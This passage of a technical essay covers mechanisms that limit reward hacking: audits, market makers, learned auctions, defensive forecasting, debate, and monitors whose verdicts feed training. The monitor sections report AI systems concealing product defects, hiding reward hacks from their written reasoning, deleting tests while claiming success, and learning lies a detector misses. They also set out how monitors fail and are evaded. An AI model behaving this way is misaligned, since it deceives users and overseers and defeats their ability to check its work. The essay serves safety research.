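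The only equilibrium has 10% bad work, however large the solver's penalty. Suppose cheating brings the solver a benefit of 1 that it keeps even when caught. If getting caught also reduces its reward by 10, the equilibrium audit rate is 10%. Raising this penalty to 20 halves the audit rate but leaves the amount of bad work unchanged. To reduce bad work, designers have to increase what the auditor gains from catching it, or reduce what the auditor loses on audits and false alarms. Training may not settle at this equilibrium, which is not generally stable.

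Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs or abstained, and another tried to write a test that would expose a bug. A controller chose among eight reward tables according to how well each had recently worked. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate benchmark, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for a model trained with a fixed pass/fail reward. But the model trained with changing rewards abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run.

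### A market maker with a ceiling on its losses

Audits make each act of cheating unprofitable on average. Another kind of mechanism limits the total that all participants can win, whatever they do. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes one for prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay 1 if a particular outcome happens.

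An automated market maker sells the shares and buys them back. If traders hold q₁ shares of the first outcome, q₂ of the second and so on, the market maker calculates

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Anyone who changes the holdings pays the resulting change in C. The current price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum in the brackets, so the prices always add up to 1 and work as probabilities.

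If outcome i happens, the market maker pays out qᵢ. It has collected C(q) − C(0), where C(0) is the cost function before anyone holds shares, so its loss is

qᵢ − C(q) + C(0)

The sum in the brackets includes e^(qᵢ/b), and its other terms are positive, so C(q) is always greater than qᵢ. The loss is therefore less than C(0). With no shares sold, all n terms equal 1, so C(0) is b ln n. For b = 100 and two outcomes, this bound is about 69.

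For example, a trader who raises the price of an outcome from 50% to 80% pays 91.6 for 138.6 shares and makes a profit of 47.0 if the outcome happens. A second trader who then raises the price to 99% makes 21.3, so together they win 68.3. Later traders can win only what remains of the 69.3, plus whatever other traders lose, even if they all know the outcome in advance.

The rule also rewards honesty, because a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade does best by moving the prices to their own probabilities (*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, 2008). A trader who plans several trades might first move the price the wrong way to mislead others, but the market maker's loss is still capped.

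Lowering b reduces the possible loss but makes the price easier to move. Moving the price from 50% to 80% costs 91.6 at b = 100 and 9.2 at b = 10. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) shows that this trade-off is general. Among market makers with the same worst-case loss, none can be harder to move than another at every price. A market maker with a cost function based on a quadratic score never loses more than b × (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of outcomes, so its loss stays below b however many outcomes there are. *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (2010) gives a general condition for the loss to be bounded.

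A learned evaluator could set the opening prices without removing the limit on the market maker's loss, as long as no opening price is zero. The market maker could then lose at most b × ln(1/opening price of the true outcome). At b = 100, this limit is 22 if the evaluator gave that outcome 80% and 461 if it gave it 1%.

An evaluator that changed the prices freely after each trade would lose this protection. Suppose a neural network sells a share at 0.40, raises its price to 0.45, buys the share back and returns to 0.40. A trader can repeat this and gain 0.05 each time. A cost function rules this out because a sequence of trades that ends where it started has a total cost of zero. To keep its loss bounded, the evaluator would have to charge for every change through one fixed cost function, make participants pay when they move a price in the wrong direction, and settle the bets on an outcome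 that someone observes.

### Learned auctions

When no formula guarantees that exploiting a mechanism is unprofitable, designers can measure how much a participant could gain by exploiting it and train the mechanism to reduce that gain. The standard measure in auction research is called regret, which is different from the regret of a policy.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10, and the only rival bids 6. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest bid of 10 earns nothing, while a bid just above 6 earns almost 4. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, both bids earn 4. A bidder's regret is the most they could gain by misreporting their values while the other bids stay the same. This bidder's regret is 4 in the first auction and 0 in the second.

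Economists had no general formula for the auction that raises the most revenue from several bidders and items while keeping regret at zero. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, therefore trained a system called RegretNet. One neural network decides who gets each item, and another decides what they pay. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a set of true values for each bidder.
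2. For each bidder, start from a false bid and improve it with 25 gradient steps.
3. Adjust both networks to raise revenue and reduce the gains from those false bids.

The weight on regret increases for as long as bidders can still gain by misreporting.

In settings with a known best auction, RegretNet nearly matched that auction's revenue, with average regret below 0.001. In one case it earned 0.554, slightly more than the maximum of 0.550 for a truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues explain that it could do so because a small incentive to misreport remained.

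An evaluator's regret would be the most proxy reward a policy could gain by giving a response other than the one the designers want. PET and Adv-RM are similar in that both search for overrated responses and then train the reward model to score them lower. RegretNet has the advantage that the bidders' true values are known during training, because the researchers generate them.

The measured regret can still be lower than the true regret, because it is the gain from the best false bid the search found, and a better one may exist. Dütting and colleagues tested a finished auction by running 2,000 gradient steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, but they acknowledge that their method may not find a global optimum. Suppose a lie is profitable only if the bid on each of ten items falls within a particular tenth of its range, and nothing outside that region leads the search towards it.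 Only one random bid in 10 billion is in the region, so 1,000 starting points will almost certainly miss it. Averaging can also hide large gains. If a bidder can gain 0.9 by lying under one set of values in 1,000 and nothing under the others, the average regret is 0.0009.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that such estimates can be substantially too low and depend heavily on the number of starting points, the number of steps and the learning rate. It proposes a measure that takes less computation, based on a lower bound for the true regret. Because the true regret may be higher than this bound, the measure can reveal a bad auction but can't certify a good one. Exact checks can certify an auction, but they are slow. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), verifying each of ten learned auctions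 took between 21 and 100 minutes, even though the networks had only one input per bidder. A language model has far too many possible responses for a comparable check.

### Forecasts that no bettor can beat

An evaluator that predicts whether experts will approve a response is making a forecast, and a bettor can profit from its errors. Suppose the forecast is a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the experts approve and 0 if they don't. A bettor with a stake of S gains S × (y − p), where a negative stake is a bet against approval. Defensive forecasting, which *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) credits to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, chooses forecasts so that the bettor cannot profit.

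The forecaster must know in advance how the stake depends on the forecast. If that dependence is continuous, there are three possibilities:

- The stake is zero at some forecast. The forecaster chooses that one, and the bettor gains nothing.
- The stake is positive at every forecast. The forecaster chooses 1, and the bettor can only break even or lose.
- The stake is negative at every forecast. The forecaster chooses 0, with the same result.

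The bettor therefore never makes money, whatever produces the outcomes.

The same method works against many strategies at once. If 1,000 strategies each start with a thousandth of a unit of money, the forecaster can add up their bets and choose a forecast at which the combined bet cannot make a profit. Their combined money then never exceeds one unit. If no strategy can lose more money than it has, none can multiply its money by more than 1,000. Over 10,000 rounds, that is an average growth of at most 0.07% per round.

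A forecaster that defeats a particular class of betting strategies is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. If it rained on only half of those days, someone could grow rich by betting a small part of their money against rain on each one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) derives calibration results from the similar idea of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve.

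Some betting strategies are discontinuous, such as switching sides when the forecast crosses 50%. If an opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every fixed forecast is badly wrong and a bettor using this strategy always wins. Forecasters can defeat such strategies by choosing at random between nearby forecasts, such as 49% and 51%, provided the opponent can't predict which. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) covers both continuous and discontinuous strategies and notes that some calibration results need very little randomness.

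The protection covers only the chosen class of strategies. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated but will lose to a bettor with satellite pictures. For an evaluator, the important strategy is to bet against whichever response has the highest score. If experts judged the selected responses and this strategy could not profit against the forecasts, the evaluator would stop overestimating them on average, which would remove the optimizer's curse over time. A policy might still find patterns in the errors that no strategy in the class exploits.

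*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers a forecaster who benefits from influencing the audience and may deliberately fail a calibration test if the punishment is small. A large enough punishment makes failures vanishingly rare, as in the audit inequality.

### Prover–estimator debate

A related idea appears in debate, a proposed method for supervising AI on questions that people cannot judge directly. One AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and a second tries to find a false one. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime, while finding its factors may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that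 at least one of these claims is false but not which one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have the opponent give probabilities instead:

1. The prover divides the main claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for whether the smaller claims are true.
3. The prover picks one claim and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
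4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to ±(y − p), the same form as a bettor's gain. Here y is a true/false answer for the claim, based on the estimator's next set of probabilities or, in the last round, on human judgement. If exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each claim a 1% chance of being false, so the prover gains almost nothing by picking one.

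Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computation comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth on average. However, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step, and this factor is about a billion when there are ten claims.

For honest provers to win, their arguments must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the main claim is that most do. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100, because one error is enough to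 overturn it. The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim.

Without a stable argument, a true claim may lose, but the limit on a dishonest prover's reward still holds, so the method is less useful but still safe. Even with stable arguments, the difference in reward between truth and falsehood can be tiny. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1/256.

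### From traders to policies

Of these mechanisms, the audits have been tested in experiments that train language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The guarantees for market makers and defensive forecasting are theorems about traders and bettors, RegretNet's results are for simulated bidders, and the debate guarantee is a theorem about idealized debaters. Applying market or auction guarantees to reward models is an analogy. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) scores language models' forecasts by their calibration and by the return from betting on them, but it doesn't measure how well a mechanism withstands a policy trained to exploit it.

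The analogy to prediction markets is weakest where nobody observes an outcome. A market on an election settles when officials count the votes, but a user may never learn whether a plausible medical answer was right. Designers could settle the bet with a stronger evaluator, but the policy could then learn to exploit that evaluator's errors. Li and colleagues say their audits have the same limitation, since they assume a reliable check that the policy can't influence.

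A ceiling on losses can also be very high. If each of 100,000 training prompts has its own market with b = 100 and two outcomes, the total loss could reach 6.9 million. Lowering b reduces both this figure and the reward for useful information.

Above all, the bound applies only to the mechanism's payments. A market maker loses money, so limiting its payments limits the damage. In training, the damage comes from the behaviour that rewards reinforce. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, so even a small total reward can teach a policy to invent medical advice.

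## Monitors whose verdicts count in training

A monitor can follow everything an agent does, while an audit checks a sample of finished work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) explains that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes while working), or both.

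A monitor's flag can block an action or alert a person without affecting training. If the flag also lowers the reward, the monitor becomes part of the evaluator, and training can reinforce any misconduct the monitor misses.

### When flags deter misconduct

Suppose misconduct earns g more than honest work before any penalty, and each flag subtracts P. The monitor flags a share m of misconduct and a share h of honest work. The expected penalty is mP for misconduct and hP for honest work, so misconduct fails to pay if

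g < P × (m − h)

If h is zero, this is the audit inequality with P = g + F. For the monitor, m − h corresponds to J for pass/fail graders.

With flag rates of 90% for misconduct and 2% for honest work, and a penalty of 1, the right-hand side is 0.88. Misconduct with a gain of 0.5 then leaves the policy 0.38 worse off than honest work. If the policy reaches another kind of misconduct, with the same gain but a flag rate of only 40%, the right-hand side falls to 0.38 and misconduct leaves the policy 0.12 better off than honest work.

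A test of the monitor could easily hide this problem. If one test case in 11 is of the second kind, and the monitor flags 40% of those and 95% of the others, its average flag rate is still 90%. The kinds of misconduct don't stay in those proportions during training, so deterrence depends on the lowest flag rate among the kinds that the policy can reach and gain reward from.

If the monitor flags 40% of cheating, a penalty above 1.32 would restore deterrence. At 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 16.7, and at 2% no penalty works, because the monitor flags honest work just as often. Large penalties also distort the choice between honest methods. Suppose one legitimate method earns 0.2 more than another, but the monitor flags it 30% of the time instead of 2%. Even a penalty of 1 would make the first method less rewarding than the second.

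Flag rates near 40% do occur. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. In test conversations where there was a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time. The monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials, even though training put no reward pressure on the reasoning and the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Another 700 steps of training, designed to make the reasoning easier to monitor, made the model disclose defects more often and raised the share of remaining deceptions that the monitor caught.

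### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions involve misconduct. At the same flag rates of 90% for bad sessions and 2% for honest ones, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, are correct. For 90% of flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.1% of honest sessions.

Real rates of misconduct can be this low. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language-model judge to look for two behaviours in 8,600 sessions with coding agents. The behaviours were overselling success, as when an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert, and weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. In a public dataset, the judge found severe cases of each in just under 2% of sessions. In sessions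 from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. At a rate of 0.1%, only 4% of the example monitor's flags would be right. If Zhang's judge wrongly called 1% of sound sessions severe, those errors would make up about half of the rate it found in the public dataset. Zhang designed the judge's instructions particularly to avoid false positives among severe cases.

The deterrence condition doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, because it compares only the expected rewards of two actions. A monitor can therefore deter misconduct even if most of its flags are wrong. But in the example, more than two thirds of the penalties would fall on honest work, which adds noise to training and discourages any honest behaviour that looks suspicious.

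### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

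During training, wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

If those last two figures count the same hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46 while acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty changed the model's writing far more than its behavior.

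Training rewarded missed flags, which are overestimates because a hack that the reasoning didn't mention scored higher than it deserved. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by giving up the hack and its gain, or it can keep both by not mentioning the hack. Raising the penalty would increase the reward for silence. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

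OpenAI researchers had warned of this in 2025. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, they reported that directly optimizing a model's written reasoning may improve performance in the short run, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause the model to hide its intent. They recommended against applying strong optimization pressure to the reasoning of frontier models.

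### Training with a lie detector

A monitor can also influence training through the labels. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a setting where cheap annotators prefer lies they don't notice, while expensive annotators recognize lies and prefer the truth. The setup saves money by using a lie detector to select which responses the expensive annotators review.

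The experiment used about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the other denies it.

The experiment had four stages:

1. Cundy and Gleave trained the detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on the true labels of 5% of the examples.
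2. They simulated the annotators' choices on the remaining examples, with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time.
3. They trained policies on these choices with either DPO or GRPO, mostly starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For GRPO, they first fitted a reward model to the choices.
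4. GPT-4o counted the lies in the trained policies' answers to new questions. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

Three of the resulting policies illustrate the range.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns a reward of 2 − 3t, which is less than the 1 for the truth once t exceeds a third. With the 57% detector, the average lie had an expected reward of only 0.29, yet the policy ended up lying almost all the time. Nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold, because training with GRPO had led the policy to lies that the detector missed, and each of those still earned 2.

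With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO writes several answers to each question and learns which ones score well, while DPO sees only one fixed pair of answers per question and has little chance to learn what the detector misses.

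The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detection rate of about 68%, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero, while weak penalties led to about 90% undetected lies. With a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

Even with a 91% detector, undetected lies should still have earned more reward than honest answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that such lies were too rare in the data for the reward model to learn this. In another test, a more powerful reward model, trained on the true reward values, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Part of the honesty may therefore have depended on the reward model's limitations, and better reward models could require better detectors. But detectors that read activations also become more accurate in larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear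 trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They recommend a detection rate above 90%, a training method with little exploration, a strong KL penalty for moving away from an honest reference policy, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. The 90% threshold comes from one dataset, with simulated annotators and starting models that developers had already trained to be honest. They doubt that such a strong KL penalty is practical for frontier reasoning models, whose developers are using weaker and weaker penalties.

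### Penalty, measurement or trigger for review

The same monitor can penalize misconduct in training, measure how common it is, or alert people to it. Its errors have different consequences in each case.

| Use | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | Training can reinforce the missed misconduct | Honest work loses reward |
| Held-out measurement | The measured rate is too low | The measured rate is too high |
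| Trigger for human review | The misconduct goes ahead | A reviewer loses time |

The case for a training penalty is that it changes the policy's behaviour directly, at a scale human reviewers can't match. Cundy and Gleave's honest policies show that it can work. But the monitor needs a high flag rate on every kind of misconduct the policy might learn that would increase its reward, and developers can't measure that rate on kinds they haven't seen.

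A held-out monitor never affects the reward, so training has no direct incentive to exploit its errors. If developers know both flag rates, they can also correct the measurement:

rate of misconduct = (share of sessions flagged − h) / (m − h)

In the example with 10,000 sessions, the monitor flags 2.88% of them, and the formula correctly gives 1%. Suppose developers then add a training penalty for sessions the monitor flags, and all the remaining misconduct is of the kind it flags 40% of the time. If the true rate is still 1%, the monitor flags 2.38% of sessions and the formula gives 0.43%. The penalty has therefore made the estimate less accurate, and the error makes the training look successful even though the rate of misconduct hasn't changed.

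Even when a monitor is kept out of the reward, developers can still select models by its verdicts. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, each with misconduct in 2% of sessions, and test each version on 500 sessions with a perfect monitor. The version with the fewest flags will show a rate of about 0.9% on average, because picking the lowest of 20 noisy estimates favors one that is low by chance (the optimizer's curse). Testing that version on fresh sessions would correct the estimate. Choosing among 20 versions still applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps against the monitor's verdicts.

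Human review can correct false alarms before anyone acts on them, and it can stop harm in progress. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes monitoring as a way to prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. The difficulty is the number of false alarms, which a second check with independent errors can reduce, as with pass/fail graders. In the example, a second monitor with the same flag rates would keep 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 4 of the 198 false ones, so 95% of the remaining flags would be right. Missed sessions would rise from 10 to 19.

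A lie detector can need a different threshold for training than for review. At one threshold, Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies and flagged 0.1% of truthful answers. At another, it caught about 91% and flagged 1%. If 1% of answers were lies, 87% of flagged answers would be lies at the first threshold and 48% at the second. Reviewers with little time would prefer the first threshold, but at that threshold, honesty after GRPO training depended on a strong KL penalty.

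A monitor still affects training when people review its flags, if the reviewers' verdicts become labels. In Cundy and Gleave's design, the expensive annotators corrected every false alarm but never saw the lies that the detector missed, and GRPO trained the model to tell those lies.

In 2026, Google and OpenAI both described keeping at least some monitoring separate from training incentives. Dragan and Popa used the accidental penalty to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system designed to let people intervene before incidents escalate. Its layers are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It lists as a separate concern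 how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade monitoring.

This separation may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe. The paper found that better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues track such properties in pre-release tests of frontier models and report that many are weakening, some faster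 than expected.
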